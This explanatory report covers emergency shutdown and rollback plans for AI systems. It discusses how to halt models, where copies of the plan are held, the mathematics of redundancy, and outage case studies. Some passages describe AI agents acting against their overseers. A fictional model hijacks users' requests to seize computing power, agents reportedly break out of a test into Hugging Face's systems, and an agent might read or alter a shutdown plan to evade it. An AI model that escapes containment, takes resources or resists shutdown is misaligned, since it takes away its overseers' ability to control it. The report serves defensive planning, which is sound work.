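# Emergency shutdown and rollback plans for AI systems: duplicate copies, outside custody and testing

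## What an emergency plan contains and who can hold it

An emergency plan for an AI system is a written set of instructions for stopping the system, restricting it, returning it to an earlier version or winding down the services that depend on it. It also lists the events that should prompt these steps, the people who may order them and the access those people need. In *Deployment corrections*, a paper for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) set out what a developer should do when a model proves dangerous after its release. They found very little earlier public work on the question, and adapted the routine that cybersecurity teams use for break-ins, which is to prepare, monitor, act and recover. They call the actions "deployment corrections", which range from blocking one user to destroying the model.

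An emergency shutdown or rollback plan can be out of reach when someone needs it. A developer may lose its network, and with it the internal pages that hold the instructions. The few engineers who know the procedure may be ill, asleep or gone. Management may also be able to stop a model but prefer not to. In each case, it matters who else knows how to stop the model.

### Capability, plan and authority

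People who discuss a "kill switch" for AI tend to merge three things. The capability is the technical means, such as an administrator's account that can shut down servers or a breaker that cuts power to a hall of machines. The plan is the knowledge of which means to use, in what order, and what side effects to expect. The authority is the right to give the order. An organisation can have any one of these without the others.

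A fictional case in the paper by O'Brien and colleagues shows how they fit together. Between one and two in the morning, about 15% of a popular model's answers stop matching the questions. An automatic limit cuts off everyone except a short list of essential users. By five o'clock the security team has concluded that somebody hacked the service, but the chief executive and the head of security are asleep. The team leader consults the playbook, decides that the danger justifies an emergency shutdown without further permission, and goes ahead. The team learns later that the model itself hijacked other users' requests to gain computing power. The playbook gave the team leader both instructions and grounds to act alone. If it had been stored on a system that the attack had disabled, the team would still have been able to shut the model down but would not have had the playbook's authority to do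 so.

Cloud companies, which own the machines that run most large AI services, may be able to take a model out of use entirely, depending on contracts and technical permissions, but only the developer can switch off individual features. A cloud company acting alone would also lack a list of the hospitals or power companies that need a warning first. A government agency might have the legal authority to order a shutdown, but neither the technical means to carry it out nor that list.

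A second copy of the plan helps a team that has lost its network or its experts. It does little if management is unwilling to act, unless the holder of the copy can give orders or pass it to somebody who can. Such unwillingness is realistic, because pulling a model costs revenue, breaks customers' software and may send business to less careful rivals. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its language model Galactica after three days, before many products could come to depend on them. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will hesitate more once other firms have built on their models.

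### What a usable plan holds

The 2023 paper asks for a plan that defines the risk scenarios and their triggers, the members of the response team and each person's role. Someone who had to act from the document alone, without the usual tools or colleagues, would need more. A usable plan holds at least:

- Triggers, the observable conditions that start the procedure. In one example from O'Brien and colleagues, evidence that a user is designing a dangerous new pathogen leads to an emergency meeting, at which the company limits the model to safety-critical users and moves everyone else to the previous generation. Some failures are too fast for meetings: a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour in 2012.
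- Named decision-makers and their deputies, with a rule for the case where nobody senior answers. A company can also let any of several people stop the system, as Toyota did with the cord that any worker on its production line could pull.
- Runbooks, the step-by-step technical procedures that an operator follows during an incident.
- Contacts at cloud providers and major customers, in order of urgency. Safety-critical customers come first, and they should already know what they will fall back on, whether an older model, ordinary software or human staff.
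- Break-glass access: emergency credentials that work when the normal login system does not, and that leave a record whenever anyone uses them.
- The location of the known-good version, meaning an earlier model and configuration that engineers have checked and kept ready. A digital fingerprint of the files lets an operator confirm that nobody has altered them. The same page should list every place where the current model runs and every partner that has its own copy.
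- Evidence to preserve. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wants organisations to have transcripts of what their agents did, access logs and records of network traffic, if possible in a form that nobody can change afterwards, as Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, reports.

### Halting a model

A halt begins with inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests. A large service runs many copies of the model on many machines, and a gateway distributes requests among them. Operators close the gateway to new requests, end the requests in progress and then shut down the copies. They must also switch off the software that replaces failed copies, or it will start new ones within minutes.

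The next part of the plan covers credentials. Many models now work as agents. Software, often called a harness, connects the model to files, accounts and tools so that it can act as well as answer. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* points out that an instruction to stop does little while the agent can still use its tools. Operators therefore revoke the keys, tokens and logged-in sessions that give the agent access to other systems. Some tokens can't be revoked and remain valid until they expire, which is one reason to follow the NCSC's advice to give agents credentials with the shortest workable lifetime.

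Training jobs need a separate shutdown order because they commonly run on different machines managed by a different team. A model in training may already be using tools in software environments, so it could still do harm after the public service is shut down. Before ending the job, operators save a snapshot of the weights (the numerical parameters that make up the model) because investigators will want it.

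The remaining step is to cut the agents' connections. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC published interim advice on 20 August 2026 that organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" at once. The advice followed several incidents in which AI systems took unsanctioned actions, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Turner, stopping the agent's own process may not be enough, and operators may also have to restrict network access and disconnect the agents from the machines that run the model. A runbook has to spell out these steps, since an agent may run in a customer's office while its model runs in a data centre abroad.

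The order of these steps depends on the emergency. If agents are loose on the internet, it makes sense to cut the network first. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that after the UK AI Security Institute's test agents acted without permission, the institute ended its tests and quarantined the affected environments, then disabled access to the models for all users later that day.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) is a framework for catastrophes in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and it addresses how far a halt must reach. Gruetzemacher separates accidental loss of control, such as automated systems interacting too quickly for human supervision, from adversarial loss of control, in which an AI system works against the people trying to stop it. For accidents he proposes circuit-breakers, automatic cut-offs that engineers install beforehand and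 can quickly reset, like the trading halts in stock markets. Against an adversary he proposes an escalating series of deliberate measures, each needing authorisation. Authorities first monitor the system more closely and isolate it, then deny it computing power and shut down networks. In the most extreme case, they cut electricity and accept catastrophic damage to prevent something worse.

His framework also requires responders to contain the system and then eliminate the threat before they lift the containment. An adversarial system might have left dormant copies of itself on other devices, in which case restoring the network would bring back the threat. No incident has yet tested the higher levels of the framework, but this order is useful at any scale because it gives the plan a condition for restarting as well as for stopping.

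### Rolling back, and what a rollback cannot undo

A rollback replaces the running model or its configuration with an earlier version. The running model has at least five parts, so an operator who restores only the weights may create a combination that nobody has tested.

The operator first fetches the old weights, checks their fingerprint and loads them. The system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation, has to match the restored model, since a newer prompt may describe tools or rules that the older model was not trained to handle. The safety classifiers, smaller models that screen requests and answers, also have to match. Engineers tune them to a particular model's behaviour, and the wrong pairing can let harmful material through or block harmless requests. Tool permissions determine what the model may access or change, and the rollback should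 not restore permissions that the company has since withdrawn. The serving configuration includes the maximum length of a conversation and the routing of requests. Changing it can break customers' products even when the rollback succeeds. For example, if the older version accepts only shorter texts, requests over its limit will fail. Operators then try the restored combination on test questions and a small share of the traffic before they open it to everyone.

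The earlier version may have the same fault, so a plan whose only remedy is to go back one version cannot fix a flaw shared by several generations. In the fictional night-time emergency, the company decides not to replace the model it has shut down with any older one until it has checked whether the older models would also seize computing power.

A rollback also does not undo what the system has already done. An opinion article in Gulf News gives the example of an agent that has sent a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the payment, and halting further changes to customer records leaves the earlier changes in place. Files and notes that the newer model wrote for its own later use may also survive, and the older model could then read them. Some harm cannot be corrected. O'Brien and colleagues observe that once a user has circulated a pathogen design, containment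 of that incident has failed, and new restrictions can only prevent the next one. The plan therefore needs a procedure for tracing and repairing what the system did, separate from the procedure for replacing it.

No emergency plan can guarantee the shutdown of a model whose weights have been published or stolen, because anyone who has the files can copy them and run the model on their own machines. O'Brien and colleagues exclude openly released models from their framework for this reason. The only remaining option is to ask cloud companies to find and shut down copies on their hardware, which does not affect copies running elsewhere.

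### Where to keep the plan, and with whom

These works contain little about where to keep the plan. O'Brien and colleagues propose circulating it to the teams that handle the triggers and updating it periodically. They also suggest a shared playbook with cloud companies and regulators, and mention that governments could require developers to file their response plans, as operators of nuclear and chemical plants must. They do not discuss a backup or an offline copy. The executive summary of Gruetzemacher's framework covers measures and who must authorise them, but not storage, although many of those measures would fall to governments and network operators, who would need their own copies of the instructions. The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called in August 2026 for "clear plans for responding when the unexpected happens", but neither Turner nor Infosecurity Magazine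 reports any advice from the agency on where to keep them.

A copy of the emergency plan can be held in five main ways, which differ in whether the custodian (the person or body holding the copy) can read the plan, release it to someone else or execute it.

| Arrangement | Read | Release | Execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| One internal copy | Yes | Only as management allows | Yes |
| Internal offline duplicate | Yes | Only as management allows | Yes, with break-glass credentials |
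| Commercial escrow agent | Usually not: the deposit stays sealed | Yes, under the contract's conditions | No |
| Filing with a regulator or licensed auditor | Yes | Only as confidentiality rules allow | No, though a regulator may have power to order a halt |
| Custody split among several holders | Not alone | Only when enough holders combine | Only if their shares also unlock credentials |

A single copy on the company's own document system is the easiest to keep current, but it is unavailable if the network goes down. An offline duplicate, such as a printed binder or an encrypted drive in a safe at another site, would still be available. However, the same management controls both copies, so the duplicate doesn't help if management is unwilling to carry out the plan.

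Escrow means depositing material with a third party, who hands it over when agreed conditions are met. Software customers use it to obtain a supplier's code if the supplier goes bankrupt. The contracts often give the depositor time to object before a release, which suits a bankruptcy better than an emergency that lasts hours. Unlike an escrow agent holding a sealed envelope, a regulator or auditor can read the plan beforehand and point out its flaws. O'Brien and colleagues cite American rules for chemical plants under which the responsible department reviews each site's security plan and approves or rejects it.

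Split custody usually relies on a threshold. The developer encrypts the plan and divides the key into, say, five shares, any three of which rebuild it. The plan can still be decrypted if two holders are lost, and two dishonest holders learn nothing by combining their shares. However, three holders have to be reachable during an emergency.

Custody is independent when the developer does not control the custodian and the custodian's systems do not depend on the developer's. The offline duplicate is not in independent custody because the developer controls whoever holds it. An escrow agent that needs the developer's login service to open the deposit does not provide independent custody either, even if the two companies are legally separate.

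An outside custodian can execute the plan only with working credentials or control of the machines. If the custodian is given credentials, anyone who steals them can shut down the service at will. The cloud provider already controls the machines, so the shared playbook is the most direct way for an outside holder of the plan to stop the model. But the provider also earns money for every hour the model runs, and if its network fails, its copy of the plan may become unavailable at the same time as the developer's.

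## What theory says about extra copies and outside holders

A cloud provider's copy of the plan is of little use if it disappears in the same outage as the developer's. Engineers have studied this problem in machines since the 1950s, when the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to get reliable answers from unreliable computers by running several at once and taking the majority result. Their calculations apply fairly well to copies of a document, but less well to the people who hold them. Social scientists' studies of nuclear guards and oil-spill plans are more useful for understanding those people.

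### Losing every copy at once

Suppose each copy of a plan has probability p of being unreachable when somebody needs it. If the developer keeps n copies and their failures are independent, the probability that all of them are unreachable is pⁿ. With an illustrative p of 0.05, a single copy is unreachable one time in 20, and three copies are all unreachable one time in 8,000.

Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, explains that engineers and regulators like this multiplication because it gives them reliability figures far higher than they could establish by testing. He also collects cases in which it misled them. A Boeing 747 can fly on one of its four engines, so the industry considered the loss of all four practically impossible and taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. In 1982 a British Airways 747 flew through volcanic ash and all four engines stopped.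 On a Lockheed L-1011, the same mechanics serviced all three engines and left the oil seals off each one. The European rocket Ariane 5 carried two identical guidance computers, and in 1996 a number too large for their software shut down both, a few milliseconds apart.

Engineers call such an event a common-cause failure: one event that disables several supposedly separate copies or safeguards at once. The simplest way to allow for it is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975, according to Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*. A share β of each copy's failures comes from causes that hit every copy together, and the rest strike the copies separately. The chance of losing all n copies is then roughly

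βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

With p = 0.05, three copies and β = 0.1, the shared part contributes 0.005 and the separate part about 0.00009. The total is about 0.0051, or about one in 200, compared with one in 8,000 if the copies failed independently.

Adding more copies does almost nothing to reduce the shared part. A fourth copy lowers the total probability from 0.0051 to 0.0050, and adding more can't bring it below 0.0050. Making the copies less alike works better. The probability that two copies with β = 0.02 are both unreachable is about 0.0034, which is lower than the probability for a hundred copies with β = 0.1.

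The value of β is hard to know. Rausand and Lundteigen describe the checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety electronics, which gives values between 1% and 10% for sensors and for the valves and switches they control. Humphreys's 1987 checklist gives values from 0.1% to 30%, and weights operating procedures more heavily than physical separation. Both rest on expert judgement, and Rausand and Lundteigen report criticism that the IEC 61508 scores seem a bit arbitrary. Emergency plans have no comparable record of failures, so β = 0.1 is a guess.

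It is easier to look for what the copies have in common. Rausand and Lundteigen's list of "coupling factors" includes the same software, location, procedures and maintenance staff. For an emergency plan, likely coupling factors are a shared login system, a shared cloud provider, a password manager that holds the keys to every copy, and one engineer who edits them all. A printed binder avoids most of these, but if it is kept in a safe whose combination is recorded only in the company's password manager, opening the safe still depends on the network.

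Keeping copies on different storage media does not guarantee that they will fail independently either. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's handbook for its risk analysts, *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), includes an example from the Sequoyah nuclear plant. In 1998 the packing failed in both a motor-driven and a turbine-driven water pump, although the plant had two types of drive so that one pump could stand in for the other. Similarly, a binder and an encrypted drive can both contain the same wrong telephone number.

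The beta-factor model assumes that every shared failure affects all the copies, so it leaves out events that affect only two of three. Nuclear operators now mostly use more detailed models, but the NRC still considers the beta-factor model useful where data are scarce. For three copies of a plan, if anything, it overstates the chance of losing them all. Suppose 6% of a copy's failures also affect exactly one other copy and 4% affect all three. Shared failures still make up 10% of the copy's failures, but the chance of losing all three copies falls from 0.0051 to about 0.0023.

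### Secrecy and split custody

Each additional full copy is also another place from which the plan can leak. An intruder could learn from a leaked plan which alarms start a shutdown, who can order it and where the developer keeps the clean version of the model. Suppose, again for illustration, that each holder leaks the plan in a given year with probability q = 0.02. With three holders, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%, in one year and about 45% over ten years. Scott Sagan, who studies politics at Stanford, has found a similar pattern in employees who betray their organisations, with the danger low on any given day but high over time, as Stanford News reports in *Insider threats often go undetected in high-security organizations, Stanford scholar finds*.

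Split custody reduces this danger. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) gives the method for dividing the key into any number of shares n so that any k of them can rebuild it, for any k up to n. Copies of the encrypted plan can be stored in many places.

For k = 2, the method works because it takes two points to determine a straight line. Suppose the secret is 7. The developer picks a random slope, such as 5, and calculates 7 + 5x at x = 1, 2 and 3. The arithmetic wraps round at 11, as hours do at 12 on a clock, so the results are 1, 6 and 0. Each holder receives one result. Any two holders can work out the slope and follow the line back to x = 0, where its value is 7. A single holder learns nothing about the secret, because for each of the 11 possible secrets, exactly one slope gives a line through that holder's point. A real encryption key requires replacing 11 with a number nearly 80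 digits long, and a threshold of k holders requires replacing the line with a curve of degree k − 1.

Padlocks can enforce the same rule, but they require an impractical number of locks and keys. *How to Share a Secret* begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. They would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys.

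In a two-of-three scheme, the plan is unreachable if at least two holders are unreachable, which has probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³, or about 0.0073. It leaks if at least two holders leak their shares, which has probability 3q²(1 − q) + q³, or about 0.0012 a year. Both figures ignore common causes. The table compares this scheme with other arrangements, using the same illustrative p and q. The middle column adds common causes of unavailability, and the last column assumes that leaks are independent.

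| Arrangement | Unreachable, independent failures | Unreachable, β = 0.1 | Leaked within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full copy | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Two full copies | 0.0025 | 0.0070 | 0.040 |
| Three full copies | 0.000125 | 0.0051 | 0.059 |
| Two of three shares | 0.0073 | 0.011 | 0.0012 |
| Three of three shares | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.000008 |
| Three of five shares | 0.0012 | 0.0059 | 0.00008 |

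When β is 0.1, three full copies are only about twice as available as two-of-three shares, but about 50 times as likely to leak. Requiring all three holders gives excellent secrecy but is a poor choice for an emergency, because a single absent holder can block the plan. Three-of-five shares are more available than two-of-three shares and less likely to leak, but they require paying, training and keeping in touch with two more custodians.

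These figures overstate the benefits of split custody in some respects. Leaks can have common causes too. If a tenth of them come from a flaw in software that every holder uses, the two-of-three scheme leaks with a probability of about 0.003 a year instead of 0.0012. Leaked shares also accumulate. If the developer never replaces them, the chance that two of the three have leaked within ten years is about 9%. Replacing all the shares every year reduces that chance to about 1%, because shares from different years don't work together. An outside custodian is also harder to reach at three in the morning than a stored file. If each holder is unreachable one time in five at that hour, the two-of-three scheme fails about one time in ten.

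### Stale copies

A plan that people can reach may still be out of date. Suppose changes that make the plan wrong occur at random, on average λ times a year, and somebody checks and corrects it every τ years. On average, a change falls halfway between two checks and leaves the plan wrong for τ/2 years, so the plan is wrong for roughly λτ/2 of the time. Rausand and Lundteigen use the same expression for safety equipment whose faults only testing reveals. With one such change a year and quarterly checks, the plan is wrong about 12.5% of the time. The exact formula, 1 − (1 − e^(−λτ))/(λτ), allows for more than one change between checks and gives 11.5%.

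That is more than 20 times the 0.0051 chance of losing all three copies in the earlier example. If a developer has one reachable copy, checking that copy more frequently would often make the plan more dependable than making a fourth duplicate would.

One change a year is also a low estimate for an AI service, since a change to any part that a rollback has to restore can make the runbook wrong. If something in the runbook becomes wrong every month, quarterly checks leave it out of date about 68% of the time. Keeping that figure below 5% would take a check roughly every three days, which no custodian will do by hand. It makes more sense to update the runbook with each change, so that engineers cannot release a new version of the model until they have corrected the runbook. Parts of the plan that change more slowly, such as who may order a shutdown, can be checked on a fixed schedule.

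If a runbook is outdated or wrong, all three copies of it have the same error (β = 1 in the beta-factor model), so comparing two copies gives an operator false reassurance. Correcting the error means updating all three. If each holder successfully installs 95% of updates, about 14% of updates leave at least one copy out of date, and the operator then has to decide during an emergency which version to believe. A version number and an expiry date on the first page would settle most such cases.

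Out-of-date instructions can do more harm than missing ones. An operator with an old runbook may restore a model that the company withdrew for good reason, instead of calling an engineer as they might with no runbook.

Downer describes a similar hidden weakness in the rudder control of the Boeing 737. A rarely used spare part could fail without anyone noticing, so an aircraft might fly for long periods "a single failure away from disaster". Problems with a sealed envelope at an escrow agent could go unnoticed in much the same way, since nobody opens it between emergencies.

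### Arguments for an outside holder

The arithmetic supports the developer's own offline duplicate about as much as one held outside. A safe in the developer's second office is as separate from its network as a safe at a law firm, and costs less. The case for outside custody therefore depends on situations where the whole developer is the problem.

The developer may be unreachable. An attack could take down its network and telephones together, and in some real outages the recovery tools have failed along with the service. A duplicate at a second site, with staff who know how to use it, is enough in most of these cases. An outside copy adds to this only when nobody at the company answers, and then the custodian has to know whom to give it to, which in practice is probably the cloud provider.

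A developer that can be reached but refuses to act is a harder case. If the regulator has a copy of the company's own shutdown procedure, and it gives a time of two hours, management can't easily claim that a safe shutdown would take weeks. But the same management writes the updates. A company that expects a dispute with its regulator can make its filings vague or late, so that the copy is out of date by the time the regulator needs it. Even a holder with the power to order a shutdown therefore needs to test the copy against the real system.

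The case for outside custody is stronger when a company becomes insolvent. Engineers leave and unpaid cloud accounts lapse while customers still depend on the model, and nobody inside the company has much reason to maintain the instructions for shutting it down. Financial regulators require large banks to write resolution plans for this kind of problem. Escrow suits a bankruptcy, but it doesn't provide funding. Whoever holds the plan, it can't be carried out unless money has been set aside to pay for computing and a few engineers while the service winds down.

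An outside copy can also help protect the plan from tampering after a break-in. Intruders who control a company's network could edit the runbook so that it restores a compromised version of the AI system or deletes the logs. Investigators could find the change by comparing the runbook with an independent copy. But if the intruders altered the original before the last update, the custodian's latest copy would contain the change too. The custodian therefore has to keep old versions that the developer cannot overwrite, and a person has to approve each change.

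A newer worry is that the developer's own AI agents may be able to read or alter internal files, since many developers let agents work on their code and documents. An agent trying to avoid a shutdown could learn from the plan which alarms to avoid and which machines the operators would isolate first. It could also change an address in the runbook. This worry is harder to dismiss since July 2026, when agents broke out of OpenAI's test and into Hugging Face's systems. An ordinary agent could also damage a document by mistake.

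An offline internal duplicate would protect against alteration as well as an outside copy would. Neither would stop an AI system from reading the plan if staff drafted it on the ordinary network, so they would need to write the sensitive parts on separate machines. An outside custodian, such as a law firm, could also expose the plan to the system it is meant to stop by using the developer's own model to index its documents.

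### Arguments against an outside holder

The most obvious objection is that copies can leak, and the calculation above supports it for full copies. Choosing custodians carefully helps less than one might hope. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* warns managers that guards can be part of the threat, and that people tend to assume a well-liked colleague is trustworthy. It describes a 2011 assassination in which the killer was the victim's principal guard and had worked with the family for seven years. Secret sharing answers much of this objection. So does leaving credentials out of the outside copy, since a leaked description of a shutdown does less damage than leaked credentials.

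The problem of slow updates is harder to solve. A commercial deposit may need a signed delivery and a check of its contents, and a regulator may want to review each revision. The developer could instead send every change to the custodian automatically. This would keep the copy more current but make it less independent, because mistakes, sabotage and deletions would reach it along with corrections. Keeping earlier versions helps undo some of the damage, as long as someone can identify the last good one.

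An outside holder also divides responsibility. In an emergency, the developer may think the regulator will give the order, while the regulator waits for the developer. The solution is to write down who acts first and how long the next person must wait before acting instead. This works better with two holders than with five.

Company lawyers are likely to worry about legal risk. A plan that lists dangerous failures is evidence that the company foresaw them, and the company can't control who sees the plan once another organisation holds a copy. Lawyers may respond by removing specifics, including details an operator would need. A law that keeps such filings confidential would reduce the problem. Courts can often make a company produce its internal documents anyway, so giving a copy to an outsider may add less risk than it seems to, but the company would still have an incentive to write vaguely.

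A government could misuse its copy of the plan to silence a service it disliked or to put pressure on the company that runs it. Even a plan without credentials would help it do so, because officials who know exactly which account to freeze or which cloud provider to call can act faster and with less cooperation from the company. The added risk is arguably small, since such a plan gives no new power over the machines and a government with authority over the developer can already send it orders. A threshold scheme in which the government holds one share, and needs a court or an independent auditor to supply another, would limit misuse but add delay in a real emergency.

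Most outside holders cannot carry out the plan themselves, but their copy is still useful as instructions for someone who can. The plan should name that person or company, and the holder should have the telephone number on paper.

### Sagan on the dangers of redundancy

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials and experts wanted more guards at nuclear plants. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan warned that additional guards could make a plant less secure. He gave three reasons, each of which weakens the case for a different kind of custody.

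An extra component can add a new way for the whole system to fail. Downer illustrates this with an imaginary aircraft that can fly on a single engine. Each engine fails on one flight in ten, and one in ten of those failures is an explosion that destroys the plane. With two engines, the chance of disaster is about 2.8% per flight. With four, it rises to about 3.9%, because the added risk of explosion outweighs the added protection against losing every engine. At a nuclear plant, the equivalent of the exploding engine is a guard who helps the attackers. For an emergency plan, it is a holder who sells the document or misuses the credentials in it. The objection is therefore strongest against keeping several full copies, especially copies that include working credentials. It is weak against threshold schemes, because one bad holder cannot reveal anything alone.

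Sagan's second reason was social shirking, the tendency of people to do less when they know that others are on duty. In *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), the designer Don Norman gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. More than 100 people had reviewed it, but it crashed, apparently because switches had been installed upside down. Shirking is a risk when a developer, an auditor and a regulator all have a duty to keep the plan correct. Under split custody, even a conscientious holder will not notice that the plan is out of date, because no holder can read it alone.

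The remaining reason is overcompensation, which means that people take more risks once they feel protected. Norman gives the example of drivers going faster when they wear seat belts. A developer might release a model sooner because a shutdown plan is on file. This is most likely where a regulator has approved the plan, since managers can cite the approval to justify the release.

Norman adds that when a safeguard gets in the way of work, the most dedicated employees are the ones who defeat it. If the official runbook is in a safe, engineers will keep copies on their laptops. The company then has extra holders it does not know about, whose copies nobody updates.

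The evidence for Sagan's mechanisms is weaker than the examples suggest. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated them on a computer. When the guards included traitors, adding guards reduced security, and shirking made that effect worse. Overcompensation did no direct harm but left the system more vulnerable to a traitor. However, part of the result came from assuming that the capacity to supervise guards stayed fixed as their number rose. The paper also reports objections from other specialists, including Yellman's objection that Sagan overemphasised the pitfalls.

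Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, made the most precise reply. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is worthless. Bunn assumed instead that each additional guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current value. The force was then much more effective than in Sagan's version and never collapsed. With a reduction of 5%, its effectiveness rose to nearly 100% and stayed there. No public data showed which assumption was right. Bunn also pointed out that a larger force makes it possible to require two people for every critical task, which protects against a single traitor.

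Bunn is persuasive about guards, because more guards can keep adding strength against a larger attack. Extra copies of a plan stop helping sooner. On the illustrative figures with β = 0.1, a third full copy saves the plan in about one emergency in 500 but adds nearly two percentage points to the yearly chance of a leak. Even a little shirking would cancel that small benefit. A second copy is much easier to justify because it cuts the chance of having no plan from 0.05 to 0.007.

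### Clarke on "fantasy documents"

Sagan's argument assumes that the plan would work if somebody followed it. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Clarke studied plans that had no chance of working, which he called "fantasy documents". His cases include the plans companies wrote for cleaning up oil spills in Alaska's Prince William Sound before the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground there.

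In a review of the book, Guillén (2001) recounts its example of the US Postal Service's plan for nuclear war, which set out the chain of command, the replacements for officials who died and the available transport. In the early 1980s, members of a Congressional committee asked who would be left to write or read letters.

Clarke explains such plans as a form of persuasion. Organisations with dangerous activities have to reassure regulators, courts, neighbours and the press, and a detailed plan makes an unknown danger look like a manageable risk. Planners often borrow from emergencies they understand. Electricity companies regularly deal with storms, so they wrote their plans for nuclear accidents on the same pattern. Clarke and Perrow found that the plans for the Shoreham nuclear plant were similarly unrealistic and drew on little or no experience. An AI developer could make the same mistake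 by adapting its procedure for a crashed server to a model that is working against its operators, because that procedure only works if the faulty system stays where it is.

Guillén complains that Clarke never quite decides whether fantasy documents are harmless or dangerous. Clarke writes in some passages that they have no effect on daily work, and in others that they make organisations less watchful because people believe an effective plan exists. Guillén suspects the second view is right but thinks Clarke needed to support it better.

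If Clarke is right about audiences, a filing with a regulator is most at risk, because it is partly meant to reassure the regulator. Having engineers at the regulator who can question the plan reduces the risk, but merely checking that every heading is present increases it. Nobody reads a sealed deposit in commercial escrow, so a fantasy plan can go unnoticed until somebody opens it. Dividing the key among several holders has the same drawback. The internal runbook is least at risk, provided that engineers use it for ordinary rollbacks and find its mistakes as they go. Clarke does not think all planning is for show, and Guillén notes that he reviews several disasters in which realistic plans reduced the harm. To find out which kind of plan it has, an outside holder could ask the developer when somebody last carried out the steps and what went wrong.

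## Computing outages in which the means of recovery failed too

In six large outages between 2017 and 2025, engineers lost both the service and something they needed to repair it. In five, the service and the means of recovery shared a network, a login system, a cloud account or a building. In the sixth, the company had several kinds of backup but had never checked that they worked.

### A shared network

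On 4 October 2021 Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline. Outside measurements in *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* (Martinho and Strickx) show that facebook.com was unreachable from about 15:50 to 21:20 UTC. Facebook (2021) traced the outage to routine maintenance on its backbone, the private network that joins its data centres. A command meant to check the backbone's capacity cut all of its connections, and a bug in the tool that audits such commands kept it from blocking this one.

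Facebook's DNS servers, which tell other computers where to find its websites, withdraw from the internet automatically when they cannot reach the data centres. During the outage they were still running, but nobody could reach them. Many of the tools that engineers use to investigate outages also failed because they relied on DNS. The company's out-of-band access, a backup connection to its equipment, was down too, and Facebook does not explain why. The ISP Column (2021) quotes an employee who told NBC News that staff were "just sort of standing around", with no internal tools and no way to open other companies' tools.

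Facebook had to send engineers to the data centres. It had designed the buildings to keep intruders out and the routers to resist tampering, so getting in and making changes took extra time. After restoring the backbone, the engineers brought services back gradually, because a sudden jump of tens of megawatts in power use could have caused new failures. They had practised this in drills that took whole regions offline, but no drill had covered the loss of the entire backbone. Facebook still considers better everyday security worth a slower recovery from a rare accident.

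### A shared login system

The shipping company Maersk lost its login system on 27 June 2017 to NotPetya, malware that spread from an accounting program used for Ukrainian tax returns. According to Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US firms*, Andrew Powell, who became the company's head of information security a year later, said most of the damage happened in seven minutes. Adam Banks, then in charge of technology, ordered the network shut down, which took six to eight hours according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025*.

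The worst loss was Active Directory, the database that a Windows network uses to decide who may log in and what they may open. Servers called domain controllers each keep a copy and pass changes to one another. Maersk had 150 of them, according to The Cipher Brief. That many copies would protect well against independent failures, but these were online together, and the malware destroyed every copy it could reach. One controller survived because a power cut had switched it off before the attack. The Cipher Brief places it in Ghana, but Powell and Banks both say it was in Lagos, Nigeria. Maersk collected the controller's drive by company jet, and engineers used it to rebuild the login system in nine days. Banks estimates that having the drive saved up to four weeks. Maersk took three months to get fully back online.

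Other losses made the recovery harder. The index to Maersk's backups was on an infected server, so engineers had no catalogue of the backups that had survived. The office telephones ran over the dead network. Banks had his assistant write telephone numbers on paper, and employees organised much of the recovery in WhatsApp groups on their own phones. Banks told a conference in 2019 that Maersk had no plan for losing all its computing at once, according to Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk's tech chief*. It had merged its plan for working without computers with its plan for repairing them. It now keeps the two separate, so that the people planning how to work without computers must assume they have no technology at all.

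*World's biggest shipping company counts cost of cyberattack* (2017) gives the company's estimate of the cost as $250 million to $300 million. In 2025, Banks put it at $700 million, excluding lost revenue. The published accounts do not explain the difference.

On 18 November 2025, a login failure also locked out customers of Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for other organisations' websites. According to Prince's *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (2025), a change to database permissions doubled the size of a file used to detect automated visitors. The file then exceeded a limit in the software that handles traffic, and the software crashed. Failures began at about 11:20 UTC, most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and all systems were normal at 17:06. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) puts the main failure at about two hours and ten minutes, roughly an hour less than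 Prince's timeline.

Customers change their Cloudflare settings through a control panel. Its login page used Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for telling people from bots, which had failed in the same outage. Customers who were not already logged in therefore could not use the panel from 11:30 to 13:10. The problem returned from 14:40 to 15:30, after the main repair, because a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed the panel. Customers with an open session or an API token (a credential that lets software change settings without the login page) could still reach their settings, but for at least one security product, changes made during the outage either failed or spread very slowly.

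Cloudflare's engineers had a similar problem, because security controls kept some of them out of the tools they needed. In a report on its repairs, Cloudflare says that before the outage only a handful of people had emergency "break-glass" access, which worked for few tools. The company has since built backup login routes for 18 important services.

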